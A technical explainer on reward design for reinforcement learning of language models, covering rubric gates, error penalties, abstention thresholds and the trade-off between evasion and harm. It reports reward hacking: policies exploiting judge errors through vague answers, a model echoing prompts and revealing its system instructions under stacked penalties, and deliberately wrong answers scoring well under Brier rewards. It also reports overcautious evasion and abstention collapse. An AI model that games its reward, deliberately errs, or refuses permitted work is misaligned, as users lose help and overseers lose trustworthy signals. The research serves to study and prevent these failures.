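Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with several reward models. They used scores from a high-quality reward model as the "true" reward, in place of human preferences. Five of the reward models ranked 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. Another ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers nearly equal scores, and training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training with one inaccurate model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. That advantage may not last, because with longer training the policy can start to exploit an inaccurate model's mistakes.

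These experiments used RLOO, which compares answers within a group but does not divide by the standard deviation of their scores. GRPO does, so scores that are close but not identical are less of a problem with GRPO.

A judge can give nearly everything the same score even when the rubric allows a wide range. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write plans that a second, fixed model used to solve coding and mathematics problems. Half the reward depended on whether the solution was correct, and the other half included a quality score for the plan. When an ordinary language model scored the plans using a rubric, it gave 573 of 600 a perfect 1.0. The resulting system solved 51.5% of coding problems, compared with 54.9% when a specially trained reward model scored the plans and 52.3% when the reward depended only on correctness.

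The specially trained model learned to separate sound plans from flawed ones because its training data paired good plans with versions containing planted flaws. Han and colleagues did not test whether it could separate excellent plans from good ones.

Some developers avoid groups with equal scores by removing easy prompts. *V-Rubrics* discarded questions that its starting model answered correctly in all eight attempts. It kept those the model never answered correctly, which made up 36% of the training set. A reward for the final answer alone would often score every attempt at these questions zero, but partial credit for correct observations can still rank the attempts. Removing easy prompts makes less sense for writing, where a prompt that every answer passes may be the best for teaching quality.

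### A gate for partial failures

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a gate to train a model that answers questions about images. Their rubrics label each criterion as essential or additional and give it a weight from 1 to 3. A criterion's score runs from 0 to 1, where anything below 0.5 counts as a failure and anything from 0.5 up to but not including 1 as partial success. The whole reward becomes zero in either of two cases:

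- the answer fails at least one essential criterion
- the answer only partly meets two or more essential criteria

The reward is zero if an answer fails the essential criteria, and otherwise it is the weighted sum of all the criteria. Repetition loops, mixed languages and excessive length also reduce it to zero. The rule for partial success lets an answer make one small mistake on an essential criterion without losing the whole reward.

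Before applying the gate, Yu and colleagues stretch each criterion's scores within the group because some automatic checks give similar scores to very different answers. A transcription with one mistake and another with ten might both score above 0.9. If every answer in the group reaches a set threshold, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1.

Stretching the scores can interact badly with the gate. Suppose one answer scores 0.99 on two essential transcriptions and another scores 0.95 on both, with the threshold at 0.5. Stretching lowers both of the second answer's scores to 0.5. These count as two partial successes, so the formula gives the answer zero reward. Designers can avoid this by applying the gate to the original scores and stretching only those that measure quality.

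Yu and colleagues compared their method with training on the correctness of the final answer alone. Across three training sets, their method's average score on 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher. But the two methods differed in the criteria, the judging method, the stretching and the gate, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

The evidence for the veto in *V-Rubrics* is limited in the same way, because none of the following comparisons removed it. Training on final answers alone gave an average of 66.25 on general and knowledge benchmarks. Adding the rubric raised it to 67.74, and scoring each criterion separately within the group raised it to 68.04. With separate scoring, an answer that is the only one of 12 to meet a criterion gains an advantage of 3.3 times the criterion's weight. If half of the answers meet it, each of those gains an advantage equal to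 the weight. Rare merits therefore count for more than common ones, but rare failures also count for more than common failures.

Han and colleagues came closest to testing conditional credit for quality. Their full reward multiplied a plan's quality score by how much the plan raised the second model's success rate, so a polished but useless plan earned no credit for quality. The system solved 54.9% of coding problems with this reward. When they added the quality score without the condition, it solved 51.6%, slightly fewer than with correctness alone. This supports the idea behind a gate, though the condition also gave the policy new information about which plans helped.

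A judge's mistakes do more harm under gates and vetoes. In the essay example, if the judge wrongly fails the complete essay on one essential, the essay loses 5 of its 14 points under the sum and all 14 under the gate. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the essentials that answers meet, and its mistakes are independent, about 10% of sound answers get a zero when there are two essentials, and about 40% do when there are ten. A designer should therefore keep the list short and use criteria that the judge can check reliably. *V-Rubrics* sensibly does not apply the veto if the judge's reply is missing or unreadable.

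### When silence earns credit

An empty answer contains no false claims, padding or bad advice, so it meets every criterion that requires their absence. Suppose a rubric has seven presence criteria and three of these absence criteria, each worth 1 point. The empty answer earns 3 out of 10. An attempt that meets one of the seven presence criteria but commits two of the three faults earns only 2. In a GRPO group with three such attempts and one empty answer, the empty answer's advantage is +1.73 and each attempt's is −0.58.

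One apparent fix is to subtract the credit that silence would earn. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, do this with the formula

reward = (points earned − points for silence) / (maximum points − points for silence)

Silence now scores 0 and a perfect answer scores 1. But if every answer in the group responds to the same prompt, this rescaling subtracts the same amount from each score and divides by the same number, so the advantages stay the same. Fan and Yoon also raise negative scores to zero, which does affect training because the faulty attempt no longer scores below silence.

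Another fix is to multiply the credit for absence criteria by the share of presence criteria the answer meets. The table compares these options on the 10-point scale, before dividing by 7 in the second and third columns. The good attempt makes six of the seven required points and has no faults.

| Answer | Sum | Silence credit subtracted | Subtracted, minimum of zero | Absence credit multiplied by share of content |
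|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty attempt | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Good attempt | 9 | 6 | 6 | 8.6 |

In the last column, even a faulty attempt scores higher than a blank answer, which suits an essay better than a question about drug doses. A gate on the required content would also give a blank answer zero. *V-Rubrics* prevents the problem by giving no points for avoiding a pitfall, so a blank answer can at best tie with one that triggers the veto.

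### Credit for content that isn't there

Few trained models return an empty answer, but many can avoid faults by writing a vague one. A vague answer may also earn credit for content it doesn't contain, which Fan and Yoon call vacuous credit. Vacuous credit is a judging error, whereas an empty answer correctly passes criteria that only require the absence of a fault.

In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have follow-up visits and whether that depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

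Fan and Yoon tested how common this is by taking 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and deleting everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases it had originally credited, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When they trained Qwen3-8B on medical conversations using these judges, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell.

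Their remedy has the judge score each criterion on three things: whether the answer meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. Removing both these checks and a cap on scores for answers that make unsupported claims lowered results by 1.2 points on one medical benchmark and 2.6 on another. Each figure comes from a single training run.

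Yu and colleagues reduce the judge's discretion in a different way. For criteria with a definite answer, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. In one test, the question was which part of a power station uses coal and water to make steam. A response described "the main heat exchange vessel" at length but never named the boiler. A judge that scored the response directly gave it full credit, while the extractor found no answer. Across responses that omitted a final answer, extraction reduced the rate of mistaken credit only from 15.1% to 11.5%.

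### When penalties add up

Several small penalties can together outweigh any reward for quality. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) describe this happening in a system that trained a model to write posts for the social network Bluesky. Each post received a reward, typically between 0.1 and 0.8, based on its similarity to earlier successful posts. To stop the model gaming this score, they added separate penalties for echoing the prompt, writing similar posts, repeating phrases, using repetitive patterns and leaving the post empty.

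The combined penalties reportedly outweighed the rewards, and the model reverted to text it had seen often. It first echoed its prompts and then output its system instructions, even though one penalty was for echoing.

The paper's figures for these penalties conflict. It says that the initial penalties added up to as much as 0.85, but the amounts it lists add up to between 0.85 and 1.00. It then says that a later reduction cut the maximum from 2.8 to 0.85. The listed amounts also appear in the paper's training settings, so they are probably the reduced penalties, and 2.8 was probably the original maximum. Even the reduced total breaks Krishnan and Evans's own rule that combined penalties should not exceed half of a typical positive reward, which here would be at most 0.4.

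The maximum total penalty affects whether a creative post is worth the risk. Suppose a creative post scores 0.6 if it avoids all penalties and a stock post always scores 0.2. If creative posts that go wrong lose the full 2.8, creative posts have a higher expected score than stock posts only when less than 14% of them go wrong. If the maximum penalty is 0.85 instead, that threshold rises to 47%.

The study is too small to establish that stacked penalties caused the echoing. It used one model with 0.5 billion parameters, its first training run lasted 347 steps, and each batch contained eight posts. Krishnan and Evans also rewrote the system instructions when they tried to fix the problem, so the improvement may not be due to the smaller penalties. The first run had collapsed into identical posts consisting of a title and a link. This format probably scored slightly above average until every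 post used it, and then there was no training signal left to change it. Krishnan and Evans suggest instead that the model settled on identical posts because they produced no training signal, but the absence of a signal doesn't reward anything.

Their rule about proportion is still useful. Designers should also check whether several penalties punish the same fault, since one repeated phrase could count as repetition, as a pattern and as similarity to other posts. Applying only the largest of these penalties, or capping their total, would keep the overlap from multiplying the penalty.

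### Adding penalties as faults appear

A designer can add penalties during training, as faults appear, instead of writing them all beforehand. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, published in October 2026, takes this approach. It avoids penalties for faults the policy never commits, and it can catch tricks that nobody foresaw. But it responds only after a fault has appeared, so a known danger still needs a penalty or gate from the start. Penalties can also accumulate, as they can in a fixed list, if the designer never removes any.

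Fan and Yoon adapt a rubric during training but limit how much it can change. After each stage, they give more weight to the groups of criteria that the policy fails most often and less to the others. No weight can rise by more than 20%, and a minor criterion can't outweigh a more serious one. They also allow one wording change per stage, provided it improves agreement with a panel of judges and keeps the original requirement. With Qwen3-4B, freezing both the weights and the wording lowered the score on difficult medical conversations by 3.2 points.

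When Fan and Yoon retrained the original model from the start with the finished rubric, its score rose only from 8.8 to 9.0, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge. These are single runs, but they suggest that criteria suited to a policy's late mistakes may not suit its early ones. A designer who finds useful penalties in one run should therefore test them again before building them into the next.

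## Setting the penalty for wrong, harmful and evasive answers

A reader often can't tell that a factual answer is wrong, and one invented drug dose can do more harm than several correct ones do good. Designers therefore have good reason to penalize an error on such questions more than they reward a correct answer. Unlike an essay writer, the model can also abstain, so the size of the penalty determines how confident it must be before answering is worth the risk.

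### From an error penalty to a confidence threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − L × (1 − p)

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −L and abstaining scores 0, then answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than L / (1 + L). To reward answering only above a chosen confidence t, the designer sets L = t / (1 − t). C. K. Chow derived the underlying rule for pattern-recognition systems in 1970. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating the rule in the instructions of ordinary benchmarks, most of which give no credit for abstaining and so reward guesses.

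The table applies the rule to 100 questions on which a model's confidence is 0.8. The model is calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right, so it would answer 80 correctly.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Score for answering all 100 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +60 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | +20 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −100 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

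With a penalty of 9, the model avoids 20 errors and gives up 80 correct answers. This is worthwhile only if an error does more than four times as much harm as a correct answer does good. At a confidence of 0.9, the model gives up nine correct answers for each error it avoids, which is why the penalty for that threshold is 9.

Giving 1 point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for an error produces the same advantages under GRPO, since it only shifts and rescales the scores.

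The rule assumes that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. The next table keeps the penalty at 9 and varies how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

| Model's confidence | Actual accuracy | Decision | Score on 100 questions | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | Answer | +50 | +50 |
| 0.95 | 80% | Answer | −100 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 95% | Abstain | 0 | +50 |

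An overconfident model keeps making the errors the penalty was meant to prevent. Raising the penalty reduces these errors, but it also makes an underconfident model withhold even more answers that would have been worth giving.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

The easiest way to apply the rule is to tell a trained model the penalty for an error. A 2026 follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that 11 frontier models of the time responded even less. These models typically abstained on less than 1% of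 school mathematics, medical and science questions, even when the prompt set the penalty at 100.

A model that abstains often may still not be weighing the penalty for a wrong answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on trivia questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models reacted to the wording of the options and hardly at all to the penalty for an error.

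*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that abstention rose with the threshold, but the model it analysed weighted its own confidence about 1.5 times as heavily as the threshold. Any error in that confidence would therefore have a large effect on the model's decisions.

### Training with an error penalty

Training can change these habits more reliably than a prompt. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained other models with a two-valued reward that gave −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers. The models were trained on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and answered either from memory or with retrieved documents.

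Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty instead. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with each of several penalties and tested the copies on hard competition math problems from the MATH dataset.

| Model and task | Reward in training | Wrong | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG with documents | None (before training) | 43.5% | 7.7% | 48.8% |
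| Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG with documents | Two-valued | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG with documents | Penalty of 1 | 19.4% | 24.0% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CRAG from memory | Two-valued | 64.5% | 0.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CRAG from memory | Penalty of 1 | 8.7% | 66.4% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, MATH | No penalty | 11.4% | near 0% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, MATH | Penalty of 1 | 6.3% | about 6% | 87.6% |
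| Qwen3.5 4B, MATH | Penalty of 10 | 2.8% | 34.4% | about 63% |

In all three settings, a penalty of 1 removed about five wrong answers for every correct answer lost, compared with the reward that gave abstention no advantage over error. The models also mostly abstained when they should have. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the Llama model trained with the penalty abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained on the two-valued reward was wrong on nearly all of them.

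The heavier penalty on MATH sacrificed many more correct answers for each error avoided. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removed another 3.5 errors per 100 problems but lost about 25 correct answers, or seven per error avoided. If an error really does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the more cautious model still scores higher, with about 35 points per 100 problems against 25. If an error does only five times as much harm, the model trained with a penalty of 1 scores higher, by about 56 to 49. Whether a model that abstains on a third of the problems is too cautious therefore depends on how harmful errors are in its intended use.

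Wei and colleagues also tried giving −0.5 or 0.5 points for abstaining instead of 0. With 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the confidence threshold is 25% when abstaining scores −0.5, 50% when it scores 0, and 75% when it scores 0.5.

| Score for abstaining | Implied threshold | Wrong | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 57.7% |
| 0 | 50% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 56.6% |
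| 0.5 | 75% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 50.5% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral score for abstaining works best and that rewarding abstention makes models abstain too often. But they measured success as correct answers minus wrong ones, which favors answering whenever the model is more than 50% confident. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining scores highest of the three, at +3 per 100 questions compared with −2 for the neutral setting.

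*TIAR* (2026) objects that the three-valued reward fixes the threshold at 50% however hard the questions are. It proposes a score for abstaining that runs from 1, when all the model's attempts at a question fail, to −1, when they all succeed. This pushes the model harder to answer very easy questions and to abstain on very hard ones. But abstaining and answering still earn the same average reward when half the attempts succeed, so the threshold stays at 50%. A designer who wants more caution has to change the penalty for errors relative to the rewards for correct answers and abstentions.

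Each penalty also produces only one level of caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a developer who needs another level generally has to retrain the model or switch models. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to avoid this by training one model with the penalty stated in the prompt, but the model responded only weakly to changes in the penalty and did not match the separately trained models.

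Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, another open model, on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and the resulting model behaved erratically. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that it had not seen in training. It was very cautious at 0.75, answering 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 93%.

### When a heavy penalty silences the model

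A penalty can also make a model abstain on every question, including ones it would get right. Mohamadi and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. Penalties from 1 to 5 brought errors below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. At a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. At 20, the model abstained on every puzzle and never recovered.

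Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, explain at what penalty such a collapse should begin. If a model is right with probability p on an average question, answering everything breaks even at a penalty of p / (1 − p). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics problems. It answered 70% of them correctly at the start, which put its break-even penalty at 2.34. In two runs with a penalty of about 9, the model almost stopped answering. In one run with a penalty of about 2.9, slightly above break-even, it kept answering.

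According to Bottman and Oblomkov, answering can survive just past the break-even point because training makes the remaining attempts more accurate even as the penalty makes attempts rarer. Answering can recover if accuracy rises far enough before the attempts run out. A control experiment supported this explanation on logic tasks, but they didn't run that control for abstention, so the explanation is unconfirmed there.

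An average accuracy of 70% doesn't justify declining every problem. The model surely had a much better chance on some problems than on others, and a rational model would have kept answering the ones it was sure of. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how training can fail to produce this behavior. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4.5, and a model gets half of its training questions right 90% of the time and the other half right 20% of the time. Each easy question earns 0.45 points on average and each hard one loses 3.4, so answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question. Training first lowers the model's general tendency to answer, and because the same parameters handle all the questions, the model stops answering the easy ones too.

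A model that has almost stopped answering can stay that way for a very long time, even with a KL penalty to pull it back towards its original behaviour. If the model answers with probability a, the effects of the reward and the KL penalty on its tendency to answer are both multiplied by a × (1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so both effects are weak when the model rarely answers.

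Che and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering, measured on 500 held-out easy questions, fell from 100% to less than 1%. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had stopped answering questions it knew the answers to. When they removed the reward signal from the hard training questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A larger 7B model also stopped answering, and started again only after more than 6,000 steps.

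These experiments were designed to produce a collapse. The training mixture meant that answering every question lost points on average, and the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first word. In the puzzle experiments, the model reasoned before it decided, which may have helped it tell easy questions from hard ones. TruthRL's success is also consistent with this account. Its penalty was only 1, and before training the Llama model with retrieved documents was right slightly more often than wrong, so answering every question did not lose points.

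When the model rarely answers, GRPO can cancel the effect of a larger penalty because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A correct answer in its place would get +2.65. The model therefore learns to answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, even on questions that a penalty of 9 was meant to make it skip. Mohamadi and colleagues left out the division, which preserves the intended penalty.

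A designer can lower the risk of collapse by first measuring the model's accuracy on the training questions, then starting with a penalty below break-even and raising it as accuracy improves. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a schedule of this kind on logic problems where bluffing was the safe option. One model that was first trained on generous terms still answered honestly at least 67% of the time after the terms became harsher. When the same model was trained on the harsh terms from the start, its rate of honest answers fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. They did not test the schedule on abstention.

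### Rewarding accurate confidence instead

Che and colleagues recommend taking the choice to abstain out of training altogether. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c, and the developer applies the threshold only when the model is in use. A change in the cost of errors then requires a new threshold and no new training. The confidence report earns

1 − (outcome − c)²

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is a form of the Brier score, and its average is highest when c equals the true chance of being right.

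If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can earn more by deliberately answering wrong than by trying to answer correctly. A calibrated model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.79 points on average, but it earns a full point if it gives an answer that is certainly wrong and reports a confidence of 0. Che and colleagues fix this by adding a reward for correctness, which must be worth more than 1 point. With 2 points for a correct answer, the honest attempt earns 1.39 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer still earns 1.

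On the same mixture that had made the 1.5B model stop answering, this reward raised accuracy from 43% to 69%. The share of easy questions that cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. However, Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so the result may not apply to confidence that a model states in words.

Mohamadi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on MATH. Whenever scoring penalized errors, their models trained with a penalty scored higher than a model trained to state its confidence. The questions may explain the difference. The MATH model was already accurate enough for moderate penalties to be safe, while Che and colleagues chose a mixture of questions for which most penalties would be dangerous.

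A separate threshold also needs confidence estimates that are accurate for the questions users ask, because estimates that are accurate on familiar topics can be far too high on unfamiliar ones. Moon asked models whether their answers were true and used labelled questions to convert their replies into calibrated probabilities. At a threshold of 0.5, this earned more points than letting the models decide when to abstain. But at a threshold of 0.75, the method scored lower than always abstaining when the labels came from one trivia collection and the test questions came from another with more obscure subjects.

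### How evasion came to count as harmless

Harmful requests raise a similar problem, because a refusal can't give dangerous advice, just as "I don't know" can't state a falsehood. In Anthropic's early preference training, crowdworkers compared a model's responses to harmful requests and rewarded evasive ones. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request.

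The crowdworkers' choices made sense individually, since an evasive reply to a harmful request is better than a harmful one. But together the comparisons taught the model that evasion was a good response, and taught it little about when not to evade. *Constitutional AI* notes that an assistant that replied "I don't know" to everything would be harmless and completely useless. The paper's new aim was an assistant that is never evasive. Such an assistant still declines unethical requests, but it engages with the user and explains why.

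*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to offer explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models also treats unhelpfulness as having real downsides rather than as automatically safe.

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that judges the safety of the response instead of the apparent intent of the request. Training penalizes unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards help, whether direct or indirect. When a request has both legitimate and dangerous uses, the model can give general information and leave out the details that would enable harm. GPT-5, which was trained this way, was safer on such requests than o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. Its mistakes were also less severe, and it was substantially more helpful. The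 two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI reports that controlled experiments found differences in the same direction.

Scaling penalties to severity affects how much a model will attempt. If every lapse loses 10 points, even a small chance of a trivial one can make refusal the better choice. If a trivial lapse loses 1 point and a dangerous one loses 10, the penalty strongly discourages only the dangerous one. A gate still works better for the few kinds of content that no amount of helpfulness could excuse.

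### Counting evasion as a flaw

When a judge checks only for harm, a refusal is as safe as a blank answer, but there is always some chance that a helpful response will be judged harmful, either because it contains a real mistake or because the judge wrongly flags it. Refusing therefore has the higher expected score on every request, even harmless ones. A more accurate judge shrinks this gap but doesn't reverse it.

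Penalizing needless evasion can reverse the ranking of helping and refusing. Suppose a judge deducts 10 points for harmful content and 1 point for withholding help that the model could safely have given. Trying to help then scores better on average than refusing if the chance that the judge will find the answer harmful is below 10%. At a 5% chance, helping loses 0.5 points on average and refusing loses 1. When the model can't safely fulfil a request, refusing isn't needless, so it incurs no deduction and remains the best choice. The ratio between the two deductions sets the level of risk above which refusing scores better, just as the confidence threshold for factual answers sets the level of confidence below which abstaining scores better.

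A penalty's effect on training also depends on which responses the policy produces. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol is safe for a child. One response gives the correct dose and the warning signs of an overdose, a second only advises seeing a doctor, and a third gives a dangerous dose. The table shows the GRPO advantages when the penalty is 3 points for harm and either 0 or 1 point for evasion.

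| Responses in the group | Deduction for evasion | Useful | Evasive | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | +0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 |
| All three | 1 | +1.07 | +0.27 | −1.34 |
| Useful and evasive only | 0 | 0 | 0 | (none) |
| Useful and evasive only | 1 | +1.00 | −1.00 | (none) |

While the policy still produces harmful responses, training makes evasive ones more likely whether or not the judge penalizes evasion, although the penalty weakens this effect. Once the harmful responses are gone, a judge that ignores evasion provides no training signal, so any evasive habits the policy has picked up remain. Penalizing evasion lets training remove them. A judge that only finds flaws can therefore train a model to be helpful, as long as it counts failing to help as a flaw.

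The judge has to recognize needless evasion, because a flat deduction for every refusal would also penalize the refusals the designer wants. A better criterion is whether the response withholds something useful that it could safely have included, and the judge should have to name what is missing. Designers can test the judge on a mix of dangerous requests and harmless ones that look dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. They should measure harmful replies and needless refusals separately, because a model can score perfectly on the first by refusing everything or on the second by refusing nothing.

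Evasion is also harder to spot when it doesn't take the form of a refusal. A policy that loses points for "I can't help with that" may switch to a long reply full of general cautions that never gives the requested dose. On factual questions, a judge may likewise treat a vague answer as correct, wrong or an abstention. In Moon's tests of the stated rule without the added line about abstaining, more than a third of the replies that the main grader counted as abstentions did not explicitly abstain in their first sentence. A grader that looked only for an explicit abstention in the first sentence found almost none in three of the four model families. The scoring rule therefore needs to define what counts as an abstention.

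## Weighting failures against successes in the training update

The penalties covered so far are all part of the score. After the scores are converted to advantages, the training update can add another weight, for instance by multiplying every negative advantage by five. A judge that penalizes flaws heavily changes which answers fall below the group's average, while an asymmetric update changes how hard training pushes those answers down, even if the judge was fair.

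When answers are scored only as right or wrong, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels any increase in the penalty. To make failures count more, a designer has to reweight the advantages after this normalization or use an algorithm without it.

### How one update moves probability

A language model turns internal scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e^logit. Suppose a policy chooses among three answers with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. When it draws an answer with advantage A, a basic update changes the logit of each answer by

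step size × A × (d − current probability)

where d is 1 for the answer it drew and 0 for the others. The formula comes from Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, who apply it to a policy's choice of each word.

With a step size of 1, penalizing the first answer (A = −1) changes the three logits by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. The probabilities become proportional to 0.60 × e^−0.4, 0.30 × e^0.3 and 0.10 × e^0.1, which gives 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. The table shows all six possible updates.

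| Update | First | Second | Third | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Penalize the first | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Penalize the second | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Penalize the third | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Reward the first | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Reward the second | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Reward the third | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 1.08 |

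Penalizing an answer raises the logits of the other answers in proportion to the probability they already have. If the penalized answer is the policy's most likely one, the gap between it and the others narrows. If a rare answer is penalized, the most likely answer gains the most and its lead grows. Rewards have the opposite effect, so rewarding the most likely answer concentrates the policy and rewarding a rare answer spreads it out.

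Penalizing the second answer also concentrates the policy, even though an answer with a 30% chance is not rare. Luo and colleagues prove that each distribution has a single probability threshold such that, for small steps, penalizing an option above it raises entropy and penalizing one below it lowers entropy. The threshold is about 0.50 in this example, but it can be below 2% in a policy that spreads its probability over hundreds of answers.

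They also prove that if every answer the policy draws receives the same penalty, the effects on entropy cancel out on average. Penalties therefore do not inherently preserve or destroy variety. Penalizing common errors spreads probability, while penalizing unusual answers concentrates it, so a judge that wrongly penalizes unusual work reduces variety.

The example simplifies real training in two ways. A language model generates answers word by word, so a penalty on one answer also affects others that share its words. Real training steps are also far smaller.

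### Training on failures alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied the two halves of the update separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. Positive sample reinforcement trains only on the policy's right answers, making them more likely, while negative sample reinforcement trains only on its wrong answers, making them less likely. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight answers per problem in each batch.

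They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If a model makes n attempts and c of them are right, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. A high k therefore shows whether the model can still find a solution at all, however rarely. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and on AIME 2025, a harder competition.

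| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, right answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training only with penalties for wrong answers raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points and did not lower pass@256. Training only with rewards for right answers raised pass@1 by almost as much but lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points. With eight attempts per problem, the reward-trained model already solved fewer problems than it had before training. Its entropy fell quickly during training, while the penalty-trained model's entropy stayed close to its starting level.

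The gap was wider for Qwen3-4B, which Zhu and colleagues trained with its step-by-step "thinking" mode switched off. Penalties alone brought its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, about what it scores with thinking on, while rewards alone did not improve it.

The last row of the table shows their weighted variant, which gives right answers a tenth of the weight of wrong ones. It had or tied for the best pass@1 on MATH and kept most of the benefit at high k. On AIME, it beat penalties alone by one problem out of 30.

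With penalties alone, performance also declined noticeably after hundreds of updates, which did not happen with the weighted variant. Zhu and colleagues conclude that stable training may need some reward for right answers.

### Why rewards alone lost more variety

Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones would have the same effect if training could draw unlimited samples. Suppose the first of the three answers is wrong and the other two are right. Training that only rewards updates the model when it draws the second answer, 30% of the time, or the third, 10% of the time. Training that only penalizes updates it when it draws the first, 60% of the time. In both cases, the average changes in the logits are −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. Giving either the rewards or the penalties a tenth of the weight would therefore change the size of the average step but not its direction.

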